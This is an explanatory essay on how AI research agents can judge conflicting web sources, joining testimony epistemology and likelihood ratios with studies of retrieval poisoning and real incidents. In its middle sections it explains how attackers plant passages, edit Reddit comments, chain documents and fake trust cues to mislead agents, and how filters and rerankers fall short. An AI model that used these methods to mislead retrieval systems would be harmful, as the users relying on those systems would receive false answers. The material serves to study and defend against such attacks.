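# How a research agent should judge between sources it cannot check itself

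## The problem of choosing between sources one cannot check

A research agent is an AI system that searches for material on a question, reads the results and writes an answer from them. It can test some of what it reads, for example by redoing a calculation or running code. For the rest it relies on whoever wrote the page, and when two writers contradict each other it needs a way to decide between them. Plato raised the same problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers now treat it as part of the epistemology of testimony, the study of when a person may reasonably believe something because somebody else said it.

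For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched Google for whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer, and found pages for both answers. For "yes", they had an article from the health site Medical News Today about a large observational study in which people who consumed a lot of sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. A biology professor who had not worked on the study explained in the article why it mattered. For "no", they had a story by Reuters reporters, who had learned that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". That sounds more like a "yes", but the reporters also quoted the agency's critics and noted that regulators who had reviewed the evidence still authorise the sweetener. One critic, who speaks for the International Sweeteners Association,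 said the agency had relied on "widely discredited research".

An agent cannot settle this by following a hundred thousand people for years, but it can notice that the critic speaks for an industry body and that the professor had no part in the study. It might also notice that the Reuters reporters mention a French study from the year before with a similar result. That is very likely the study in the other article, so the two pages share more evidence than they seem to. The agent's designers have to work out how much weight such observations deserve, and whether they still deserve any once somebody has learned to fake them.

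### Where an agent takes someone's word

An agent usually begins by splitting the question into parts. For aspartame, it might look up separately what studies of people have found and what regulators concluded from them. It then searches, reads some of the results, searches again to fill gaps, and writes an answer, typically with links. A language model makes the decisions at each step. Engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when a model answers from documents fetched for the question rather than from memory alone.

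Retrieval can remove information about a source before the model reads it. Wan and colleagues built a simple pipeline to imitate the RAG systems of the time. One model rewrote each question as a statement and its denial, and the pipeline took the top 20 Google results for each. Software reduced the pages to raw text, without explicitly passing on the address, the date or the headings. A small model then selected the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each page that were most similar to the question. The answering model received a few hundred words of prose with no label to show who had published them. An agent that keeps the address and can open the whole page has more evidence to judge by, but it still sees only what other people chose to put there.

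The agent also relies on each step that brought a claim to it. It relies on the search engine to have ranked the results sensibly, and on Reuters to have quoted the critic correctly. If it repeats the critic's verdict on the cancer agency, it relies on the critic as well. The 13% figure had already passed from the researchers to a health journalist before any agent read it.

### The novice and the two experts

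Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, a layperson hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which of them deserves more credence. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust them enough to use them in choosing between the speakers, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding. A scientist who judges a colleague, by contrast, can compare the colleague's claims with what she already knows about the field. The novice is more like a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree, but who can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

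Goldman defines expertise by truth rather than reputation. An expert has many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. This makes experts hard for a novice to identify, because the novice can see fame and titles but not whether someone's beliefs are true.

A novice can, however, check some of what experts say. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside the field, where the novice may be able to find out, at once or later. The claim that the aspartame critic speaks for a trade association is exoteric, while the claim that the researchers properly separated the effect of sweeteners from the effect of being overweight is esoteric for almost everyone. Goldman adds in a footnote that a statement can be esoteric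 either because the novice does not understand its vocabulary or because the novice understands it and still cannot tell whether it is true. The difference between these two cases matters more for agents than it did for Goldman's laypeople, because a language model seldom has trouble with vocabulary. It can paraphrase an oncology paper fluently, and a reader may easily mistake this fluency for an ability to judge the paper.

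Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so following the argument will rarely settle who is right. The novice needs evidence about the speakers, and Goldman lists five places to look for it, without claiming that the list is complete:

- The experts' arguments may reveal something even to a hearer who cannot judge the premises, for instance if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none.
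- Other experts may agree with one side or the other.
- People who know the field may have appraised the two experts, and Goldman counts degrees and other credentials as appraisals of this sort.
- One expert may have an interest or a bias that favours a particular answer.
- Each expert may have a track record of having been right or wrong before.

Philosophers disagree about which of these cues deserves the most weight. Goldman thought track records might be the best. Grundmann, in *Experts*, replies that laypeople can seldom find out an expert's track record, and says they should rely mainly on agreement within the scientific community. Neil Levy doubts that laypeople can use these cues to choose between sources at all.

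### Default trust and blind trust

In daily life, people usually believe what others tell them without evidence that the speaker is reliable. If a stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, her listener believes her without asking for references. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) traces the dispute over this habit to the eighteenth-century philosophers Thomas Reid, who thought it reasonable as it stands, and David Hume, who thought the listener needs positive grounds for taking the speaker to be honest and competent. Tyler Burge sides with Reid. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person has a right to accept anything intelligible that somebody presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it, and this right does not depend on experience of how truthful people are. Richard Foley likewise holds that other people's opinions may reasonably influence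 us when we have no special information about their reliability.

Goldman does not try to refute this, but argues that it doesn't help when speakers conflict. A hearer may have a default right to believe each speaker, but cannot have a right, all things considered, to believe both, because the hearer can see that their claims are incompatible. To break the tie, the hearer has to use what they learn about the speakers or about other people's opinions. A hearer can also lose the default right to believe a single speaker. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem acceptable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

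On Graham's account of Burge, the right to accept testimony presupposes that accepting it is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people's capacity to understand speech formed. A hearer who leaves those conditions without noticing keeps this right, so someone surrounded by habitual liars can be entirely reasonable and still be wrong about nearly everything. That may be the correct verdict on the hearer, but a user who asks an agent about aspartame wants a true answer, and a web page written to catch a search tool is far from normal conditions.

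John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) addresses a different worry, whether having good reasons to trust an expert is enough to make a layperson's belief rational. Hardwig describes a layperson, B, who believes something because B has good reasons to think that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the research, may be unable to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still calls B's belief rational. There is far too much to check, so a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists are in the same position within their own fields. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

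In a later article, which Goldman quotes, Hardwig said that trust of this kind must be "at least partially blind" because the person who trusts lacks the evidence and has to accept that somebody else has it. In the 1985 paper, he argued that when experts disagree, a layperson can do little except suspend belief or, if that is impossible or undesirable, choose on some admittedly nonrational basis. He did allow that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, and may ask other experts who the best people are, although the best people sometimes disagree too.

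Goldman thinks the word "blind" concedes too much, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may have other reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than another's. Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that several epistemologists answer Hardwig similarly, by pointing to indirect evidence such as an informant's sincerity or an expert's record of successful predictions. Miller replies that scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that such an announcement can look exactly like a sound one to the person who hears it. Because the hearer has the same indirect evidence in both cases, Miller argues, that evidence cannot be what makes the hearer's belief knowledge when the announcement is sound.

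Miller's argument seems right about knowledge, but an agent needs less than knowledge. It has to choose the true claim more often than chance and state fairly how sure it is. A cue is good enough for this if it occurs more often with true claims than with false ones, even if it doesn't separate every sound announcement from every defective one.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Suppose a source asserts claims of some kind 70% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. The ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. To apply it, the agent writes its prior opinion as odds and multiplies:

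odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An agent that starts at even odds, 1 to 1, ends at 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. If it had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same assertion would have raised the probability to only about 21%, or odds of 7 to 27.

The arithmetic also makes it plain why default trust cannot choose. Let a second source, exactly as reliable as the first, deny the claim. The denial multiplies the odds by 3/7, which undoes the first source's 7/3 and leaves the agent back at even odds. Only a difference between the sources moves it. If the second source asserts such denials 60% of the time when they are true and 40% when they are false, the factor becomes 4/6, and the agent ends at 14 to 9, about 61% in favour of the claim. (Multiplying like this assumes that the sources err independently of each other, which on the web is often untrue.)

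The strength of a source's statement as evidence depends on the ratio between how likely the source is to make it if it is true and how likely if it is false. A source that nearly always speaks up when a claim is true may therefore still provide almost no evidence. If a hypothetical trade association would declare its product safe 98% of the time when it was safe and 90% of the time when it was not, the declaration would raise the probability that the product is safe from 50% to only about 52%.

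A research agent chooses the search that produces its evidence, a complication that hardly arises for Goldman's novice, whose evidence is that a particular expert holds a particular view. If the agent searches for "aspartame is harmful", it will probably find a page that agrees whether or not aspartame is harmful, because people have published nearly every position on contested subjects. The wording of a query does not fully determine the results, since Wan and colleagues noticed that searches for opposite statements returned many of the same pages. Still, merely finding a page that agrees is weak evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. A particular source's conclusion can be informative if that source might have reached the opposite one.

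A designer also cannot assume that a language model does anything like this calculation as it reads. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models handled purely helpful evidence well. Their confidence tended to drop when the evidence conflicted with the correct answer, but the drop was not statistically significant. Newer models may do better. A designer who wants an agent to weigh its sources should probably make the weighing an explicit step and test it.

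### How the agent differs from a human novice

In January 2019, a lung specialist who ran a hospital debated an epidemiologist on a German talk show about whether nitrogen oxides do harm at concentrations near the legal limit. As Grundmann tells it, the lung specialist was quick and incisive, the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited countless studies, and the audience did not know what to think. A glance at Wikipedia would have shown them that only the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides, and the great majority of experts shared the epidemiologist's view. An agent can routinely look this up and then read the studies.

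In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that language models store a vast amount of information about the world during training. Philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs in the full sense, but Marchal and colleagues set that aside and look at what such systems do, which is all that odds and ratios require. On some questions, the stored information means the agent is no longer a novice, and a model that can check a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it. On aspartame, however, its stored opinions are second-hand. Grundmann describes a similar case, a man called Max who knows no higher mathematics but can put any question to a friend who is a famous mathematician. Max is almost always right, but he is not an expert. A model's memory can reasonably supply the prior odds, but if its training text included the articles the agent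 now retrieves, its memory and those articles are not independent sources.

In other respects the agent is worse off than a person. People judge a site partly by its appearance, which is lost when a pipeline extracts only the raw text. This may matter little, since anyone can easily copy a respectable design. The lack of a history with the source probably matters more. Somebody who has read the same newspaper for ten years has learned where its reporters are careless. Marchal and colleagues describe the memory of current models as limited, and an agent that begins each task afresh has no record of past dealings with a source unless its designers give it a way to keep one.

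The greatest difference between an agent and a human novice is that someone writing for an agent can test different wordings on the model in private and publish only the one that worked, while a swindler talking to a person cannot restart the conversation and try another opening. Wan and colleagues showed models pairs of paragraphs that gave opposite answers to the same question, and counted how often the model's answer matched each. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made the model substantially more likely to give that text's answer. Adding scientific references had little effect or made it less likely. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so the results may not hold for current agents, but anyone with access to a model can run the same experiment on their own page. Asking a model what persuades it may not give much warning either. When Wan and colleagues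 asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings bore little relation to which paragraphs the models' answers matched.

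## How false sources are planted and what that does to a cue

An attacker who has found wording that persuades a model still has to get the agent to read it. A retrieval attack is an attempt to mislead an agent by placing or altering text that it will fetch, and a planted source is the resulting page or passage. The attacker changes only what the agent finds, not the model or the user's question.

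### Poisoned document collections

Early research studied closed collections, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a company's internal files, which a RAG system searches instead of the web. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, was the first systematic attack that worked by planting false texts in such a collection. According to *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), each planted text has two parts. One resembles the question so that the search step retrieves the text, and the other states the false answer as fact. With five such texts per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

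Korn points out that the attacked systems read only five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill everything the model saw. We can't learn much from such an experiment about how a model chooses between sources, because the model may have seen only one side.

Korn therefore planted a single passage per question, which in most of the designs competed with about nine genuine ones. All 921 questions had a document with the correct answer among the top ten search results, and every system used the same model, GPT-5-mini. One version of the planted passage contradicted the correct answer. The other followed CorruptRAG, an attack whose text dismisses the correct answer as outdated. The table gives the share of questions on which each system adopted the false answer, counting only questions that the system answered correctly with nothing planted and for which the planted passage reached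 the model.

| Design | Plain contradiction | Passage that calls the correct answer outdated |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Models that debate, one per passage | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model that sorts through thousands of passages with code | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The stronger attack succeeded about half as often when the model could search again. Both versions of the passage argued for the same false answer. Except in the debating design, Korn attributes most of the gap between the columns to the wording. Against the agent that could search again, the more artful passage worked almost three times as often as the plain one.

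The most resistant design typically had about 2,600 passages to draw on. Korn cannot tell whether it did well because it compared them carefully or because one false passage among thousands has little effect. If the second explanation is right, an attacker could presumably overcome the resistance by planting more false passages. The debating models failed to give a definite answer to 41% of the questions even with nothing planted. Korn's version of the debate design differs from the original, though, and may perform worse.

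Ordinary search components already weaken some older attacks. Many commercial systems use a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the list. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested a reranker that had not been trained on attacks. When a small open model, Llama3-8B, wrote the answers, the reranker cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to 34.8%. They then built a new attack that gets past rerankers, partly by changing about 1% of the text.

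Purpose-built filters have followed the same course. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three of them:

- A second language model groups the retrieved passages by meaning, and the filter drops those outside the largest group.
- A text comparison removes passages that open by repeating the question.
- A language model answers the question from memory and rejects passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

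On three standard sets of questions, the default setting, which relies mostly on the first two filters, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, the attack succeeded on the first set 32% of the time against the first two filters and 15% of the time with the third switched on. These tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a newer one might check passages better. The third filter is also a poor fit for a research agent, because people often send an agent to search when its memory may be wrong or out of date.

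*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies that appeared up to April 2026. Of these, 42 mainly contributed an attack that planted material before retrieval, while only four mainly contributed defences at that stage, such as checking where a document came from. Most other defences act later, and many of them assume that planted text will look unusual. It often doesn't, because attackers now write fluent passages that fit their surroundings. Many attacks also no longer depend on knowing the exact question. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 aimed at broad families of future questions or records, compared with two of the 56 defence studies.

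### A few editable pages

The open web is harder to poison than a closed collection because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or which searches the agent will run, and a new page may never rank high enough for anyone to see it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that an attacker can get around these obstacles by adding text to pages that agents already read.

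The three researchers, at Cornell Tech, gave three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions in 11 topics, including cancelling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one of these pages for several different questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. Someone who comments on such a page can therefore reach people whose questions they never anticipated.

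The researchers tested this by altering search results before they reached the agent, leaving the web pages themselves unchanged to avoid misleading real users. For each agent and topic, they picked the editable page that the agent had retrieved most often and appended about 13 words promoting something that did not exist. In one run, Co-STORM recommended a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited a Reddit thread for it.

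The altered text reached the agents in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent. Across all runs, 34–61% of the finished reports cited the altered page and 22–37% named the invented product or business. If we count only the runs in which the text reached the agent, 38–51% of reports named it. (The paper's abstract presents this last range as a citation rate, but the detailed results show that it is the rate of naming.)

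The thirteen planted words had such a large effect partly because the agents read so little of each page. Reddit blocks simple automated downloads, so the agents worked from the search engine's extract of about 25 words, and the addition made up a third of what they saw. When the researchers instead supplied whole threads, with a longer planted passage at the end of up to three of them, that passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. Even so, 30–53% of the reports named the invented item when the passage reached the agent. Opening the full page therefore makes an agent only slightly safer.

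The subject mattered too. With one altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports by agents that had seen it, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown coin. The two topics on muscle-building and weight-loss supplements were hard to attack because few editable pages came up repeatedly in them.

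That did not keep planted text out of answers about supplements. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking, sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their messages. Zhang and colleagues learned of such attacks after releasing a draft, and ran a further test on 460 questions adapted from similar forums. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports (10% of the total).

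All of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current models, and the researchers did not measure how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators. On the other hand, they put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to miss it. A real attacker would try to get it nearer the top.

### Three defences

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. The simplest was to block eight sites where users write the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops any attack through those sites. On Co-STORM, it reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers say in the abstract that this degrades the reports, but the measured score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that their scoring method mostly measures how well the model writes, and would hardly register the loss of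 first-hand accounts. That is plausible, but it means nobody yet knows how much blocking harms the reports. Blocking also does nothing about editable sites missing from the list, or about hacked sites.

A second defence is to inspect the retrieved text. Earlier attacks often used garbled strings of characters, which a filter can catch because a language model assigns them a low probability. Here the planted passages were more fluent than real Reddit posts, so such a filter would remove the real posts and keep the planted advertising. None of the three detectors the researchers tried did much better than chance. They did not test whether a capable language model could spot the planted passages if asked to look, but they calculated that checking the user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page 33–61%. For an agent whose answers matter, that increase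 seems small enough to make the check worth testing.

The third defence looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. Two reports on the same question should resemble each other anyway, so a fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Still, the attack adds a sentence or two to an otherwise normal report, and the agent writes them in its usual style, so it's hard to see what such a filter could detect.

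### Which agents read Reddit

Not every system relies on such pages. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on 1,000 questions distilled from posts in Reddit's advice and support forums. When web search was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for only 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. The researchers then repeated the questions with search required. Over both rounds, 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit. The models much more often cited institutions such as the US tax authority, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic.

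The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues counted citations in commercial products and found that OpenAI's Deep Research also cited user-written pages 0.4% of the time, while Google's Gemini Deep Research cited them 12.1% of the time. Both models that Goyal and colleagues tested are OpenAI's, so the main difference may be between companies. The open-source agents take what a Google search interface returns and do little to sort it by publisher.

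The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people value strangers' advice and a seller could profit from manipulation. Many of the questions in the other study concerned health, law or personal finance, for which official pages exist. Citation counts also leave out pages that an agent read but didn't cite. Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of over four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, so the consumer versions of these products may behave differently from the models researchers reach through an API. A designer can find out how exposed an agent is by logging the pages it retrieves and counting how many a stranger could edit.

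### How one page changes the next search

What a research agent reads in its first round of searches affects what it looks for in the second. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this by planting up to five documents that together support a false story, each using the others' conclusions as premises. In one example, a user asks about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the planted documents describe the mainstream magnetic approach as a failure that has been replaced by sonofusion, which uses sound waves. After reading this, the agent adds sonofusion to its list of things to investigate and searches for it next, which brings up more of the planted documents.

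Pan and colleagues measured the damage by extracting 30 claims from each report and calculating the share that matched the planted material, giving more weight to claims about causes and claims that framed the whole subject. Across 25 questions, five planted documents brought this share to 26.4%.

A further experiment separated the effect of the agent's plan from that of the planted documents. Extra documents increased the share of contaminated claims only when the plan gave the agent a reason to search for them. The researchers first fixed the list of subtasks that the agent had drawn up after encountering one planted document. The share stayed at 14.1% when they raised the number of planted documents available to later searches from one to five. When they instead used the list from a run with five planted documents, the share was 22.8% with one document available to later searches and 29.5%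 with five.

This makes agreement between an agent's first and later searches weaker evidence than it appears. If an agent searches for sonofusion because a planted page mentioned it, any favourable pages it then finds mostly reflect its choice of query. Longer research did not remove the problem in these tests. The false story showed up as an obvious slant in short runs, but in longer ones the agent tended to drop the slant and keep the underlying claims as plain facts, which a reader would find harder to recognise as one side's case.

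Pan and colleagues' defence is to show the model the user's original question again whenever it draws up new subtasks. On ten of the questions, this cut the contaminated share from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the reports, probably because the agent strayed from the subject less. An attacker could respond by keeping the planted documents close to the original question. The experiments used models from the GPT-4.1 generation and a simulated search without the spam filtering or site rankings of a real search engine, so the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound. Even so, the defence adds almost no overhead, so there seems little reason to leave it out.

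### Cases outside the laboratory

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that scammers had been planting fake airline phone numbers on the web, and that AI assistants were giving them to travellers as official support and reservations numbers. Some of the planted text was on government and university websites that the scammers had compromised. Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, though as a security company it has a commercial interest in saying so. The method should worry designers even if it wasn't the first, because an agent that trusts government and university addresses would have trusted these pages.

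Chatbots can also send shoppers to fake shops. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that a company called Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Nobody has established that the owners built these sites to fool chatbots. They may have built them for search engines and shoppers, and the chatbots then passed them on.

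One of the impostor sites that ChatGPT recommended copied the British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley. According to Futurism, the real company went into administration in January 2026 and another retailer, Next, absorbed it, so it no longer had an official website. An agent looking for the real site to compare with the copy would not have found one.

The third case was a prank by members of a Reddit group that tries to feed AI systems false information. In June 2026, they posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice president, JD Vance. When users asked about it, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that Trump had died. The post gave Vance's age as 205, so a human reader would hardly have taken it for news. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group has 46,000 followers, and Reddit has taken no action against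 it because it regards the group as satire. The OECD added the case to its database of AI incidents on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death (*DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, 2026). That left little time to train a model on the posts, so the summary was probably based on posts retrieved during the search.

### False testimony and hidden instructions

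In all three cases, somebody published false testimony and an AI system repeated it. A web page can also carry hidden instructions for the agent, such as to ignore its user's request or send private data to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Attackers can combine it with false testimony, but the two need different defences.

A research agent never needs to follow instructions in a page it retrieves, whoever wrote it, so a designer can aim for a strict rule that web text is evidence and never a command, even if current models don't always follow that rule. But the agent can't have a strict rule to ignore every statement that might be false, because it searches the web so that other people's statements can change its answer. It has to give each statement some weight, and an attacker can try to increase that weight.

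In Yang and colleagues' results, the reranker that halved the success of PoisonedRAG cut that of prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of ordinary disinformation only from 37.0% to 27.6%. That makes sense, since a reranker selects passages by their relevance to the question, and a false answer is just as relevant as a true one. Xu and colleagues likewise note that detecting injected instructions does not by itself prevent anyone from poisoning the collection. Even an agent that ignores injected instructions could therefore repeat false information, such as the scammer's phone number.

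### Who writes the cue, and what faking it costs

An agent can use likelihood ratios to judge sources, as it does to judge claims. Suppose a cue, such as a detailed list of references, appears in 80% of reliable sources and 20% of unreliable ones. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, so an agent that started at even odds would think a source with the cue was 80% likely to be reliable.

Now suppose that planted sources make up half of the unreliable ones, and that all of them show the cue because their authors know that agents look for it. The other half still show it 20% of the time. Among unreliable sources as a whole, the cue now appears in 60% of cases (half of 100% plus half of 20%). The ratio falls to 80/60, or 1.33, and the same agent should be only 57% confident. Reliable sources haven't changed at all. In general,

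likelihood ratio = r / (p + (1 − p) × u)

where r is the share of reliable sources that show the cue, u is the share of honest but unreliable sources that show it, and p is the share of unreliable sources that are plants carrying the cue. In this example, the ratio drops to 2.9 when p is 10% and to 2 when p is 25%. At 75% it reaches 1, and the cue carries no information. Beyond that point, showing the cue counts slightly against a source.

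Small amounts of forgery do the most damage to the cues that would otherwise be strongest, the ones that honest but unreliable sources almost never show. If only 1% of these sources showed a cue, the ratio would be 80 without forgery but about 7 with p at 10%. However rare the cue is among them, the ratio can never exceed r divided by p, which here is 8.

Planting also increases the number of unreliable sources. Suppose a cue appears on 80 of 100 reliable sources and on 20 of 100 honest but unreliable ones, so 80% of the sources with the cue are reliable. If an attacker plants 100 more sources, all with the cue, that figure drops to 80 out of 200, or 40%. A designer who kept using the 80% measured before the attack would be badly overconfident.

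The relevant figure is the share of planted pages among those the agent reads. This may be far higher than their share of the whole web, because attackers write planted text so that searches will find it. In Korn's experiment, the search step in three of the four designs picked up the plain false passage for about 61% of the questions, and the passage with the question built into it almost every time.

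How large p becomes depends on who produces the cue and how hard it is to fake. An attacker who writes a page controls its wording, and can easily give it a confident tone or a neat list of references. Votes on a Reddit comment come from other people, which should make them harder to fake. Reddit's own AI search relies heavily on these votes, and Goyal and colleagues found that the typical comment it selected had outscored 91% of its thread. But Zhang and colleagues mention automated voting as an obvious way to move a planted comment up the page. A government web address is even harder to get, but the airline scammers got one by breaking in.

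The cost of a fake matters relative to what the attacker stands to gain. If a convincing fake costs $1,000 and misleads one person, few scammers will bother. If it sits on a page that agents retrieve for many related questions and misleads a thousand people, it costs $1 per victim. The same cue may therefore be good enough for choosing a restaurant but useless for finding an airline's phone number. Some attackers aren't after money. The people who posted about rabies weren't paid for their time, so a cue that takes many hours to fake might not have stopped them.

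An agent can also produce some evidence itself. If a page reports an average and publishes the data behind it, the agent can recalculate the average, and the result doesn't depend on the page's wording. An attacker could still invent the data, but would have to make the false numbers consistent with each other.

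## Separating what can be checked from what cannot

An agent with two conflicting pages in front of it should begin with whatever it can test without trusting either author. Most pages that argue for something make one main claim and several smaller ones in support of it, and the smaller ones are often easier to test. In Goldman's terms, an esoteric conclusion usually comes with a few exoteric premises. Several kinds are within an agent's reach:

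- If the page cites a study, the agent can find out whether the study exists, and then whether it reports what the page attributes to it. The agent should search for the study itself instead of following the page's link, because whoever wrote the page also chose the link.
- If the page gives a percentage and the numbers behind it, the agent can redo the sum.
- If the page quotes somebody or dates an event, the agent can look for the words in the original document and compare the date with other records.
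- If the page offers code, the agent can run it in isolation from its other files, preferably on inputs that the page didn't supply.

These checks establish less than they may seem to. Opening a cited study shows the agent what the study reports, but the agent still has to trust that account of what happened in the laboratory. Code that runs without errors may still compute the wrong thing.

### What a failed check is worth

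Suppose a firm that repairs heat pumps claims on its blog that one brand breaks down more often than its rivals. The claim rests on the firm's service records, which nobody outside the firm can see. In support, the post adds that the manufacturer recalled a faulty valve in March 2023 and that 312 of the firm's last 1,200 repair calls, "nearly 40%", concerned this brand. The agent finds the recall in an official register, with the right date, but the percentage is wrong, since 312 out of 1,200 is 26%.

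To decide how much this mistake matters, the agent needs a rough idea of how often good and bad sources make one. Suppose careful authors fail checks like these 5% of the time and careless authors 30%, and that careful authors are right about 80% of claims like the main one and careless authors about 50%. These figures are invented, and a designer would have to measure real ones. If the agent initially thinks this author is 80% likely to be careful, it should give the main claim a 74% chance of being true before checking anything, which is the weighted average of 80% and 50%. The wrong percentage multiplies the odds that the author is careful by 5/30, reducing them from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3. The correct recall date multiplies them by 95/70, or about 1.4. The author is now slightly more likely to be careless than careful, and the main claim's chance of being true drops to 64%.

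Success on both checks would have raised the probability of the main claim only from 74% to 76%, while failure on both would have lowered it to 53%. The agent learns much more from a failure than from a success because even careless authors get most such details right. But in this example, no number of failures can lower the probability below 50%, where it stood before the agent read the post. A bad argument for a claim is evidence against it only if the claim's supporters would probably have used a better argument had one existed.

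Citing a study that doesn't exist is stronger evidence of carelessness than getting a percentage wrong. Suppose one careful author in 1,000 cites a nonexistent study, compared with one careless author in 20. An invented study would then cut the probability that the author is careful from 80% to about 7%. However, the agent usually knows only that its search didn't find the study. If its searches miss a tenth of the studies that do exist, a failed search should lower the probability only to about 74%. A designer therefore has to know how often the agent's own checks go wrong before deciding how harshly to treat a source that fails them.

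Someone who plants a false page can easily include correct sums and genuine quotations so that it passes checks. A passed check is therefore even weaker evidence of a page's reliability when the subject attracts manipulation. The agent should spend most of its effort on the claims that the conclusion depends on. The valve recall is real, but one faulty part is weak evidence that the brand's pumps break down more often than other brands' do.

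### Models that can check but don't

An agent may repeat what a false page says even when it could have shown the page to be false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with web search all judged misleading. They added these to the material that two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, and ran each agent on three models. No report endorsed the false conclusion when nothing was planted, but 54.7% did when a single document was planted per task.

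All three models that ran the agents were also among the five judges. When the researchers asked them directly, they classified every one of these documents as misleading, yet as research agents they accepted the conclusion about half the time. Being able to recognize a misleading document is therefore not enough to make an agent reject it. The experiment can't show how often direct checks like these miss a falsehood, because the researchers had discarded any document that a judge accepted.

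The agent's reports endorsed the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents reached it before it began its research, and 44.2% of the time when they arrived partway through. That rose to 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, presumably because it had little work left that could have exposed them.

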